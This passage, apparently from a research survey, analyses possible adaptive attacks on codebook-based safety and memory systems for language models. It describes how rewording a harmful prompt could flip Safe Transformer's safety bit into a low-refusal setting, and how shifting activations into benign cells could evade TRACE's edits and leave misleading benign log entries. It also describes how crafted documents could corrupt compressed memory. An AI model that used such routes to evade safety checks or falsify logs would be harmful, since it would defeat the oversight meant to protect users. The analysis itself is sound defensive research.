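No study appears to have run an adaptive attack on a codebook used to store text memory or make safety decisions. The image results can't be used to estimate the risk directly, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. An attacker who can only type has to add or replace whole words. This makes it harder to search for a successful attack, but a single word can change a model's activations a lot.

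Crossing a boundary could also do more harm in a safety system than in images, because neighboring codes can stand for opposite decisions rather than having similar effects, as image codes often do. Safe Transformer's bit depends on whether a single score is above zero, so a rewording that moves a harmful prompt's score just past zero would switch the model to the setting that refuses far less often. Feng and colleagues counted harmful answers, so we can't tell from their results how little rewording the switch would take.

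TRACE has a similar weakness, because it edits an activation only when the activation's code is classed as harmful. Shifting the activation into a benign cell would prevent the edit and put a benign code in the log. TRACE's detector might still raise an alarm, since it also uses the activation itself as input.

For text memory, the damage from an attack would depend on whether the system keeps the original text. A document worded to produce misleading codes could corrupt its entry in Memory Bank Compression. In MemCode, it could distort the search results but not change the stored text.
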